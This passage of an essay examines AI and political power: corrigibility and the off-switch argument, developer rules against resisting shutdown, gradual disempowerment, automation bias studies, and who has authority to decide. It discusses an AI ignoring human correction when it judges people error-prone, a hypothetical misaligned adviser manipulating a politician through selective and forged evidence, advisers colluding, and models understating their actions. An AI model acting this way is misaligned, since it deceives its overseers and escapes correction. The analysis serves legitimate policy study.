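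That objection is powerful, although Forethought warns that AI could also keep a tyrant's regime in place indefinitely. Another reader questioned the evidence that today's models are nice. People talk more generously than they act, and models in such experiments have nothing to gain or lose. If they did, they might behave more like people. One reader thought that Davidson's own arguments, taken together, favoured the human usurper.

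Neither side has data on takeovers, and the ranking depends on guesses about values that do not yet exist. The argument also compares two disasters, so someone could agree with Davidson completely and still want elected leaders to make every important decision. But his essay gives developers a reason to worry about building AI systems that always obey, since a human usurper would need such systems.

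### Obedience and correction

An AI that always obeys is only as good as the person or organisation it obeys. An AI that acts on its own values may do better than a bad ruler, but it may also resist repair if its developers gave it the wrong values. Correctability is an AI's readiness to let those responsible for it change it, overrule it or shut it down. Developers want an AI to resist a tyrant but accept correction from an engineer who is fixing a fault, and this is difficult because the two may send it very similar commands.

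An intelligent system will not necessarily let people correct it. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal while it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed a partial answer in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). If a system is unsure whether its plan is good, and a person knows better, the system's own aims give it a reason to let the person decide.

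Suppose an AI estimates that a plan has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the AI first asks a person who always knows whether the plan is good or harmful, that person will allow it only if it is good, which raises the expected value to 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the AI should ask. But if the person is wrong 40% of the time, the expected value of asking falls to 0.7 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 10 = 3, and an AI that chose only by expected value would act without asking.

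In this example, the AI stops gaining from human control once the person's error rate passes 30%. This is a problem for the argument that AI should have more power because leaders judge badly. An AI that shared this low opinion of leaders would have a reason to ignore them, even if the opinion were mistaken. If people's ability to correct an AI depends on its respect for human judgement, that ability may therefore fail in the disputes where they most need it.

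Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the character and priorities the company wants the model to have. It asks Claude to give human oversight very high priority during the present period of AI development, generally above its other ethical judgements. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it. Claude may still disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, like a "conscientious objector". But it may not lie to the people overseeing it, sabotage their work, escape their control or resist retraining or shutdown.

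The constitution also forbids Claude to help anyone seize illegitimate, extreme power, even if Anthropic asks. Its reason is much the same as Forethought's: rulers who seize power have always needed many people to cooperate, and AI could remove that check. If someone steals the model or bypasses Anthropic's official procedures, Claude should stop helping, but it must not deceive anyone or fight back.

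Under these rules Claude would behave like an official who refuses an order and then lets himself be dismissed. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Robert Bork, who was next in line, carried out the order. The refusals did not save the prosecutor's job, but they caused a public outcry, and within ten months Nixon had left office. An AI's refusal would have no such effect if only the person giving the order knew about it, because that person could have the model retrained and then repeat the order. If a model accepts correction, other people therefore need to know when it refuses and to control who may retrain it.

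Anthropic accepts that a model following the constitution would not resist human control even in a situation where resisting might be right. The company judges this better than trusting a model whose values nobody can yet verify. This is a reasonable bet while inspection methods are weak, but it relies on laws and outside inspectors for much of the protection against a corrupt developer. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it.

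OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its counterpart to the constitution, puts more weight on a chain of command. The company's own rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build on the model, then those from users. The *Model Spec* says a model should have no further goals of its own, and specifically rules out avoiding shutdown and enforcing law or morality. It also sets limits that no instruction can override. Both companies allow a model to refuse instructions but not to rebel, though Anthropic says more about the model's own conscience.

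Such documents state only what developers intend, and the models that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 came from these same two companies. But the documents give outsiders a standard to test models against. An inspector could tell a model that its developer had ordered it to help rig an election, then check whether it refused and whether it tried to prevent its own retraining. The model should refuse the order without resisting retraining, since refusing and then resisting departs from the published rules as much as obeying does.

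### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose control even if every AI system obeyed its lawful owner and nobody plotted to take control from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Employers need workers, businesses need customers with wages to spend, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives people influence beyond their constitutional rights. A government that needs its citizens' work has a practical reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

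As AI systems take over the work, that reason weakens. Each step may be sensible on its own. A company that automates can undercut one that doesn't, and a ministry that lets AI draft its rules gets them sooner and perhaps better written. The changes also reinforce each other. Companies that earn money with few workers can spend it lobbying for rules that suit them, while a state that taxes those companies depends less on people who might object. Citizens may keep all their legal rights and still have very little influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human control, and perhaps in catastrophe.

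Oil states offer a partial precedent. Governments that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens, and many have given citizens little say. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when the state depends less on its people, although Norway has always needed human officials, police and soldiers.

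An optimist can reply that voters could tax AI companies and share the money, and that good AI advisers might help ordinary people understand and defend their interests. Owners would also notice if obedient systems began to act against them, but most citizens would not be owners. A system aligned with a company's shareholders can still help them weaken a law that protects everyone else. The optimist's remedies are also easiest to adopt while governments still need their voters' work and taxes, before most of the delegation to AI has happened.

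Refusal does little to prevent a gradual loss of human control, because no one gives an unlawful order that an official or a model could refuse. A missile-warning service might first let software sort the sensor readings, then let it write the summary for the president, then let its recommendation stand unless someone objects. Each change might pass a fair test and reduce false alarms. After 20 years, the president would still have the legal power to decide, but the software would determine what information he received and which options he considered.

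## Leaders who decide with AI advice

Armed forces already let software prepare much of what commanders see. During the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and picks out possible targets. Senior commanders received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say in *What is Human in Judgment?* that such systems are a large part of how American forces could attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before the Iran war, twenty people in an American corps had used Maven to match a targeting cell that needed more than two thousand during the invasion of Iraq. In March 2026, the Washington Post described Claude, a language model, as central to the Iran campaign.

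Commanders still made the decisions, so these systems were advisers. The gain in speed is clear, but it is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because that depends on both the advice and how people used it.

### How advisers might have changed the pandemic

The researcher Carl Shulman gives the most detailed optimistic account in a July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He asks how the COVID-19 pandemic would have gone if officials had had AI advisers with far better judgement than people, and everyone could have confirmed that it was better. Each step in his account requires the advice to be right, the people who matter to know it is right, and those people to face consequences if they ignore it.

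COVID-19 did more than $10 trillion of damage, and experts had long expected a pandemic, so Shulman thinks governments could sensibly have spent up to $100 billion a year beforehand on preventing one. Some of that money would have paid for sensors that detect new diseases.

He then turns to the local officials in Wuhan, who may have played down the first cases to protect their careers. An adviser instructed to serve the whole country would have told them to raise the alarm, and they could have cited that advice if their superiors complained. According to the organisation's summary, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, ignoring such a warning would have been a "career-ending move".

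Whether AI advice improves leaders' decisions depends most on what happens to leaders who ignore it. Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about the illness on 30 December 2019, and the police made him sign a statement that his warning was untrue. So Wuhan already had someone giving good advice. An AI adviser would have done better only if people above the city government could see what it had recommended. It would also have had to be right with little evidence, since most clusters of unexplained illness don't become epidemics, and officials would soon ignore an adviser that recommended a quarantine for each one.

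National leaders in Beijing would have had their own AI systems to read local reports and forecast the damage to the economy and the party's reputation. Those systems might have recommended stopping travel out of Wuhan in November or December 2019. But Chinese laboratories did not find signs of a new coronavirus until late December, so advice that early would have required the sensors from Shulman's first step.

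In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out a faulty test in February 2020, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own until the end of the month. Shulman thinks an AI could have shown the president how the delay threatened his re-election and pressed him to overrule the agency. But the president didn't know whom to believe. Helen Chu, a researcher in Seattle, asked for permission to test samples she already had, and officials refused. A president hears from many experts who think an agency is making a mistake, and unlike Chu, most of them are wrong.

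Shulman argues that Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for vaccines before trials had finished, deserved at least ten times as much money. He also thinks that challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, could have brought vaccines months earlier. Politicians feared the embarrassment of paying for a vaccine that failed. If the public could see that a trusted AI had recommended the spending, refusing it would look worse than funding an unsuccessful vaccine.

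Shulman's account is less fragile than its number of assumptions suggests, because one successful step would have helped even if the others failed. If each of the three conditions has a 50% chance of holding at each of the five steps, a given step works only 12.5% of the time, but the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.875^5, or about 49%. This calculation treats the conditions as independent, which they are not. If nobody in Wuhan trusted the AI, people in Washington might well not trust it either. The later steps would also have saved fewer lives.

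Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that some political questions may be unanswerable without experiments, that people distrust even advisers with excellent records, and that politics is partly a fight for power. For example, the Democrats might have asked their own advisers how to delay the vaccine until after the election. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such matters better than others, so progress is possible, and that leaders could use systems their own allies had built or checked. He also argued that deliberate sabotage would appall most people, and that if even 5% of voters relied on honest advice about whom to blame, they could decide elections.

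These replies don't resolve the question of whose interests the adviser serves. Shulman's imagined AI persuades President Trump by telling him what would help his re-election, and on vaccines the president's interest matched the public's. Before a different election, the same adviser might tell a president that a popular war would help him win.

The third condition also gives the official less say in the decision. If he would lose his job for ignoring the AI, he has little choice but to accept its answer unless he is willing to risk his job. Stronger pressure to follow the AI's good advice also makes officials less likely to reject its bad advice.

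### AI as a check on leaders

In *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, Ozzie Gooen proposes using AI to monitor leaders and flag misconduct, as well as to advise them. Few leaders would accept constant surveillance by other people, but an AI auditor could examine their private messages and report only serious problems. Human evaluators would test the auditor without seeing the messages. For sensitive actions, an organisation could require approval from both a person and an AI, so that anyone trying to abuse that power would have to corrupt both.

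Gooen imagines organisations that are "99.99%" reliable in refusing bribes or telling the truth, though this figure is an aspiration. Governments could demand ever higher standards from AI companies before letting them build more powerful systems, which would give the companies a reason to develop the tools. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Software can be tested that many times, but the results would apply in practice only if it behaved the same way outside the tests.

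Gooen accepts that his proposal could increase the danger from AI, make government harder to understand and breed overconfidence. He would start with narrow systems that have no executive power and expand them slowly. Readers raised other problems in the comments:

- Many organisations don't use even simple aids, such as putting probabilities on their forecasts. The obstacle is that people in them gain little from better decisions, and better software would not change that.
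- Governing requires some deception. An AI that exposed a president's harmless lie to a foreign leader could wreck an agreement.
- Nobody can read a neural network's reasons. A corrupt official could train one to favour his friends and present the result as a fair algorithm.

Gooen replied that he wants AI to assist people, that outside pressure could force organisations to adopt it, and that people are black boxes too. His last reply is true but incomplete, because investigators can question a person's colleagues and look at his bank account. The first objection is also the most damaging to Shulman, because Wuhan and Washington both had people who knew better, and an organisation that ignores such people may also ignore an AI.

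### When people accept bad advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to worthless AI advice. In each of 12 rounds, a volunteer saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the volunteer answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had said that it could be wrong, but its opinions were in fact random and disagreed with the volunteer's first answer half the time.

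| | University sample | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Choices about firing reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

These are percentages of decisions, so they don't show how many volunteers the robot swayed. When it agreed with them, they kept their answer about 98% of the time. A humanlike body and manner made little difference. In the online experiment, volunteers changed 67.9% of their answers with a talking humanoid and 65.1% with a plain machine that displayed text.

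The volunteers used some judgment about when to defer to the robot. They held on more often to answers they felt sure of, and were less likely to change a correct answer than a wrong one. But they wrongly assumed that the robot was good at the task. The online volunteers rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although nobody had told them how either had done. They also had little chance of finding out, because even a good robot could disagree with them often. If a volunteer who was right 72% of the time worked with a robot that was right 90% of the time, the two would still disagree in six or more of 12 rounds in about one game in six.

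No volunteer in these experiments received random advice from a person. People who are unsure often accept a second opinion, so the results cannot show how much of the effect came from trusting a machine. The volunteers were also untrained, and no lives were at stake. Officers who had trained with a system and seen its errors might do better.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either an AI or a person. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when one should question it, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A leader who has had one briefing on AI may therefore be more likely to rely on it too much than one who has had none. People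 also responded to how competent the adviser was said to be, so whoever writes the description has some influence over the decision.

Kahn and Horowitz, joined by Laura Resnick Samotin, later repeated the test on cadets at West Point, the American military academy. Of 529 cadets contacted in May 2025, 236 completed it. Compared with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were similar in age and education, the cadets were less prone to bias and judged better when to rely on the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education helps, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets had volunteered in return for a small course bonus, and West Point selects its students. They also took the test about two years after the public sample did, by which time chatbots were far more familiar.

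Military training did not prevent automation bias in the 2003 Iraq War, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootdowns partly to errors in the system's automated identification and partly to an organisation that relied on automatic settings by default.

People watch a more accurate AI adviser less closely, as Endsley's automation conundrum predicts, but it may still be safer. Suppose one AI is wrong in 10% of cases and its user catches 60% of the errors, while another is wrong in 1% and its user catches only 20%. The first leaves four uncaught errors per 100 decisions and the second leaves 0.8. This advantage disappears if an enemy can choose when the second AI is wrong.

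### When people reject good advice

People also disregard machines that are right, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system. An article from the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, says instead that Aegis misidentified the plane as a fighter. The US Navy's investigation fits the first account better, though not perfectly. It found that Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but frightened crew members misread the data and reported that it was descending. It also found that an operator had wrongly linked a military signal to the airliner.

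*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to find out whether people and AI do better together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

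The difference between the two examples reflects a wider pattern. People and AI working together tended to do better than people alone when the people were better than the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Pairs also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text, though few of the experiments involved creative tasks.

A leader will find it hard to improve on the decisions of a more accurate AI. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and a leader in 70%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both are right in 63, both are wrong in 3, only the AI is right in 27, and only the leader is right in 7. If the leader sides with the AI in a random half of the 34 disagreements, the pair gets 80 cases right, ten fewer than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the leader has to pick the right side in more than 27 of the disagreements,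 or about 79%. People who identify birds may manage this because they know which birds they know, but a president who has never faced a nuclear attack has no similar way to tell when to trust their own judgment over the AI's.

Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments published up to mid-2023, and newer models are much more capable, but medical trials with language models found something similar. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) asked 1,298 British volunteers to work out what was wrong with an imaginary patient. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people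 using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, partly because the volunteers left out facts the models needed.

Those models are also old, and decisions about patients differ from decisions in a nuclear crisis. Better interfaces and practice could close much of the gap. Still, the results are evidence against the common assumption that keeping a person in charge combines the strengths of human and AI. That may happen when the person knows something the AI doesn't, as Petrov did in 1983. When the AI is more accurate, a human veto needs another justification, such as protection against manipulation or the right to decide.

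Jensen and colleagues, who built the nuclear benchmark, say researchers still have to study how models' tendencies affect human decisions. Escalation scores for a model alone therefore don't measure how often a president would accept its advice.

### An adviser with bad aims

The advice in these experiments was wrong by chance or by honest error. An adviser that steered leaders toward a particular decision would be more dangerous, and it could do so without lying.

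Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbouring country is preparing an attack. Ten intelligence reports arrive, all of them accurate and independent. Five are twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming, and five are twice as likely if it isn't, so together they should leave the estimate at 50%. An adviser who passes on only the first five raises the estimate to 97% without saying anything false. Adding one opposing report, to look fair, only lowers it to 94%.

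Human staff have also misled leaders by passing on only some of the evidence. In August 1964 President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam after reports of a second attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later concluded that no such attack had taken place and that most of the relevant intercepted messages never reached the officials who needed them. The messages that did reach them seemed to support the story, partly because of errors in translation and analysis. Hanyok thought that intelligence staff were covering up their own mistakes rather than trying to start a war.

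An adviser can also influence a decision by choosing which options to list. Henry Kissinger joked that officials would offer a president nuclear war, the present policy or surrender, so that he would pick the middle one. Small changes in wording can have the same effect, and an AI that had advised a president for years would be able to predict which changes would sway him.

The LessWrong essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical case in which a politician's AI tries to turn him against a loyal aide. The politician ignored the AI's advice once, on an infrastructure bill, and that cost his state $40 million. Over a month, his chief of staff mentions that the aide has been absent, a think tank criticises the aide's record, and constituents write in to demand the opposite of what the aide advised. All of this traces back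 to the AI. When the politician asks it for the case against the accusation, it gives him the weakest arguments it can find.

In this story some of the evidence is forged, but the politician's trust comes from good advice he received earlier. In the persuasion experiments described above, by contrast, strangers argued with an AI for a few minutes. The essay assumes AI far beyond today's, with hidden aims that training has failed to remove, so it describes a possibility rather than current models. Its point about incentives requires weaker assumptions. A politician who double-checks everything will be slower than rivals who trust their systems, so competition rewards him for checking less. Governments are adopting AI quickly. According to the essay, in January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans to bring Grok into the Pentagon's network and open Pentagon data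 to AI.

A second opinion is the obvious defence, but its value depends on what the second adviser can see.

| Fault in the first adviser's work | What would catch it |
|---|---|
| A false statement about a report | Anyone who reads the original report |
| Reports it left out | An adviser that searches the original files itself |
| An option it left out | An adviser that lists options before seeing the first list |
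| A forged report at the source | Someone who can question or inspect the source |
| A bias both advisers learned in training | Neither of them |

Two AI systems that read the same summary may agree confidently and both be wrong. Giving the second system its own access to the files costs more and exposes secrets to another system, but without that access it mostly checks the first one's reasoning. The systems might also cooperate. According to the essay, governments could reduce this risk by not giving copies of one AI a large shared memory.

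Even a correct warning may achieve little. A politician whose two advisers contradict each other might investigate, but he could also dismiss the conflict as an ordinary error or side with the adviser who had helped him most. Governments could set rules in advance for such disagreements, for example that no irreversible action goes ahead until a person has read the disputed documents. There would have been time for that in July 1914, but a president responding to a missile alarm can rely only on checks already built into the warning system.

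### What the nuclear pledges cover

Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Israel and North Korea have not pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use. The other seven states' pledges, collected by the Arms Control Association, vary in how much of the process they cover.

| Who and when | What people will control |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
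| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US Congress, in the defence act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| United States, May 2026 | A person "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions |

Pakistan has said it supports human control over decisions to use the weapons. Russia says human judgement plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces, but opposes writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into agreements because international law does not define them.

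The word "informing" matters most for AI advice. A pledge that covers only the decision would allow software to gradually take over missile warning, as described earlier, because the president would still make the final choice. Even a system that recommended a launch and gave the president two minutes to approve or reject it would satisfy the joint statement by the United States and China.

The 2022 pledge is stricter, but it doesn't specify how much a person has to do. An officer who reads the software's summary aloud to the president would count as involved in informing the decision. If officials accepted wrong recommendations as often as the university volunteers studied by Holbrook and colleagues did, they would reject only about 42% of the wrong recommendations. Officials' actual rate could be much higher or lower, and none of the pledges requires a government to measure it.

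A more useful pledge would cover the information people receive as well as the final choice. It could require that a person see the original readings from at least two kinds of sensor, that the software list reasons its assessment might be wrong, and that crews regularly practise with wrong recommendations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Lin says he thinks AI could help with planning and maintenance and could even strengthen human oversight, provided governments put avoiding catastrophe first. He also points out that international limits on AI would be hard to verify. Foreign inspectors would find it harder to tell what a warning program leaves out of its summary than to count missiles. Lin suggests that states set limits on themselves.

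### Threats without a human decision

Governments may also have a reason to give up human control. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because the leader making it would probably die if he carried it out. If a machine launched the missiles automatically, his fear at the last moment would no longer matter. The Soviet Union built part of such a system, called Perimeter, to retaliate if an attack had killed its leaders, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

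Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible. They asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia and made nuclear threats. Threatening to hand the launch to an automated system could make respondents more likely to believe the threat and more willing to back down than a threat that left people in control. Schwartz and Horowitz consider this dangerous because a government that wants to seize territory might copy the method.

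Survey answers are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do, and members of Parliament may be less willing to back down when a real ally is under attack. The threatened country would also wonder whether the government could still stop the machine. To remove that doubt, the government would have to disable the off switch, or appear to, and a sensor error like the one Petrov dismissed could then start the war. The other side could respond with its own automated system. Each system could then trigger the other, and nobody in either capital would be able to wait to find out whether the alarm was false.

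## Who has the right to decide

Suppose years of trials had convinced everyone that one AI system judged missile alarms and epidemics better than any president, and that no enemy could tamper with it. Many people would still object to letting it decide, because nobody had given it the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of authority. A state has de facto authority if it keeps order and people generally obey it, many of them because they think it has the right to rule. It has normative authority if it actually has that right. An AI could gain de facto authority simply because officials got used to obeying it, but that would not show that they ought to obey it.

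### Raz's test

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument that better judgement can be enough to give someone the right to decide. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it. His test, the normal justification thesis, is that people should follow an authority if doing so would help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than following their own judgement would.

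A walker in a minefield already has a good reason not to step on a mine, and he acts on it best by stepping where the engineer tells him. Raz adds that the engineer's order should replace the walker's own opinion about where to step. The earlier example of a leader who often overruled a more accurate AI shows why, since the leader and the AI together did worse than the AI alone.

Travellers in a pandemic already have a reason not to infect other people. If an AI could predict better than they could when travel would spread the disease, they would serve that reason better by obeying its travel rules, so it would pass Raz's test for legitimate authority. Its authority would be limited, because the test applies person by person and subject by subject. A virologist who could predict the spread better than the AI would not have to follow its rules, and skill at predicting epidemics would not give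 the AI authority over taxes.

An elected government could pass the same test, since it also tends to judge epidemics better than a lone traveller does. The test compares an authority's judgement with a person's own, so an AI that passes it does not automatically displace a government that also passes. If the two gave conflicting orders about a quarantine, half the population might follow each, and the quarantine would protect few people.

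### The conditions that may block it

*The Service Conception* lists the normal justification thesis as only the first of three conditions. Another, usually called the independence condition, requires that acting well on the matter be more important than deciding it for oneself. A computer might choose better spouses for people than they would choose themselves, but most people would still want to choose their own.

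The independence condition divides a crisis decision into estimating the facts and choosing which risks and sacrifices to accept. Nobody loses any valuable freedom when software estimates the chance that a satellite has seen a missile. It is much more plausible that a people should decide for itself how great a risk of responding to a false alarm to accept, or how many months of ordinary life to give up to prevent a given number of deaths. On this reading of Raz's theory, an AI may estimate that an alarm has a 91% chance of being real, but may not decide whether that chance is high enough to justify a response.

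A defender of the AI can reply that hardly anyone settles such questions now. A voter in a country of a hundred million has almost no influence over nuclear strategy, and might gladly give up that influence for a lower chance of dying in a war. This reply works if independence matters only to individuals, but Raz's test, the normal justification thesis, is incomplete if it also matters that a people governs itself. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that collective self-government does matter, and that Raz's thesis fails to capture what makes a democracy's authority legitimate.

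Raz also requires that people can know an authority is legitimate. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani takes this to mean that they must be able to form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy, though Placani thinks the requirement is open to objection. An AI that detects missiles might meet this condition, but one that orders nuclear strikes could not, even if its judgement were superb, because it has no record of such decisions for anyone to check.

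Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, expects an AI's decisions to become harder to evaluate as its ability grows. If a system closes the borders at every outbreak and no pandemic follows, its overseers must work out what would have happened had the borders stayed open. Overseers of health authorities and central banks can roughly make such judgments today. But a system far more capable than its overseers might change the world in ways they could not disentangle, and might also influence the statistics they used to judge it. Rost still considers Raz's theory the most promising route to legitimate rule by AI.

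Stephen Darwall argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. Suppose a man would be richer if he always followed his neighbour's advice about shares. He would be foolish to ignore her, but she would have no right to order him to sell or to hold him to account for refusing. By the same reasoning, a president would be unwise to disregard the advice of an AI with a good record, but that record would not give the AI a right to his obedience.

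### The expert and the boss

The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to having the right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". He rejects the argument that because some political decisions are better than others, and some people know more about which ones are better, those people should rule. Estlund can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because it does not follow from them. He thinks political authority needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, but reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

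The Wisconsin Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but it required warnings about the program's limits and did not let the score determine the sentence. Rost observes that judges can keep to this distinction only while they can form their own view. A president with two minutes to consider an AI's recommendation may be unable to do so.

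Estlund's objection is weaker in an emergency, as an example he discusses shows. After a plane crash, a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured tells a passenger to do as she says. The passenger never agreed to obey her, but he would be wrong to refuse. If an AI were clearly the best hope of preventing a nuclear war, an officer might be wrong to refuse it too. But the flight attendant had no time to ask anyone's permission, whereas a government installs a warning system years before it is needed and so has time to ask the legislature.

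The objection also supports only some human leaders over AI. American voters chose their president, but North Koreans did not freely choose Kim Jong Un, and his knowledge of nuclear weapons does not give him the right to rule them either. Someone who wants to keep AI away from North Korea's missiles needs other arguments, such as the danger of error or tampering.

### Rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher adapts Estlund's argument to software, examining what happens to the legitimacy of public decisions as governments rely more on algorithms. He defines algocracy as a system in which algorithms structure and limit people's opportunities to take part in public decisions and to understand them. He is more concerned about programs that people could not follow even if they saw them than about governments that hide their programs. A traveller who asked why the border was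 closed might receive the model's billions of internal numbers and still not understand the reason.

Danaher argues that governments would find it hard either to resist this threat or to accommodate it. If they refused to use algorithms, they would lose the better decisions that algorithms make. Having a person check the algorithms would help little if that person could not understand them either.

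How serious the problem is depends on why people cannot follow an AI's reasoning. Rost distinguishes reasoning that researchers lack the tools to read from reasoning that no human could follow with any tools. Better tools might make the first kind readable, as a judge's 200-page opinion is to a diligent reader. But an AI that governed well because it could think in ways people cannot would lose that advantage if it used only reasoning they could follow.

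*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that Danaher oversimplifies. It holds that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties. But the officials who install them do. A health minister who must explain a border closure, for example, still owes that explanation after handing the decision to software.

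### The duty to explain

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, agrees that competence gives nobody the right to rule, but he requires less understanding of the software than Danaher's worry might suggest. He wants power to serve good ends, follow proper procedures and be held by people the community has authorised. He argues that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those procedures and that authorisation exist.

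Lazar gives the example of a town that picks a hundred litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, a constable orders someone to pick up a piece of litter. He cannot show that he has any authority, so Lazar doubts that the order gives anyone a reason to obey. The town's attempt to authorise him failed because it was made in secret.

Citizens do not need a technical account of a model to make these checks. A government using an AI to close borders could show them:

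- the rule the system applies, and who approved it
- the data it uses
- whether a small change in the data would reverse its answer
- whether it treats similar regions alike
- which official or company was responsible for each step

Australia's Robodebt program shows what an explanation of how a decision was made can uncover. The program sent people notices demanding that they repay welfare benefits. A lawsuit revealed that it calculated their debts by averaging their income, a method the government had no right to use, and people could see this fault without understanding a neural network.

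Human leaders sometimes fail to meet this standard themselves. Richard Nixon secretly bombed Cambodia from March 1969, and the air force falsified records to conceal it. Congress learned of the deception only in 1973. Lazar would say that armed forces may keep secrets from an enemy but must explain themselves to elected representatives behind closed doors. Nixon's government failed to do this, which counts against Nixon but does not remove the duty.

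Leaders often break the rule, and that still matters when comparing them with AI. Investigators could rerun an AI with one fact changed, which they could never do with Nixon. A complete log kept by someone independent would also be harder to falsify than a pilot's report. But many models would give different answers on different runs, as the nuclear benchmark showed, and some models in the simulated crises described their actions as milder than they were. To find the real explanation, officials would have to test the system rather than rely on its own account.

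After a missile alarm, a government has no time to explain anything before it decides. But Lazar accepts an explanation of how a system makes decisions in general, so the government could meet its duty to explain beforehand by showing a legislative committee how the system responds to different alarms. Voters know much less about how a president would respond.

Lazar also considers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation. A patient would rather have a drug that works for unknown reasons than a less effective one that doctors understand. He replies that researchers can test the drug in trials, that patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and that doctor and patient want the same result. A government that bought an AI to order nuclear strikes could not run such a trial, and its interests might differ from the public's.

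### Could voters authorise an AI?

None of these arguments rules out a people choosing to obey an AI. Lazar bases the right to govern on democratic authorisation, and voters already authorise institutions whose reasoning few of them follow. Legislatures gave central banks control of interest rates, for example, because elected politicians are tempted to create a short boom and leave the inflation to their successors. A leader may similarly be tempted to start a war before an election or delay bad news about an epidemic, so voters might reasonably hand those decisions to an AI.

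A 1998 law gave the Bank of England control of British interest rates. The government sets the Bank's inflation target, and the Bank publishes the minutes of its meetings. Its governor must write an open letter when inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. Members of Parliament question the Bank's officials, and the government appoints new ones when their terms end. The table lists the conditions that make this arrangement work and compares them with those an AI would face.

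| | Central bank | AI that closes borders in a pandemic | AI that answers missile alarms |
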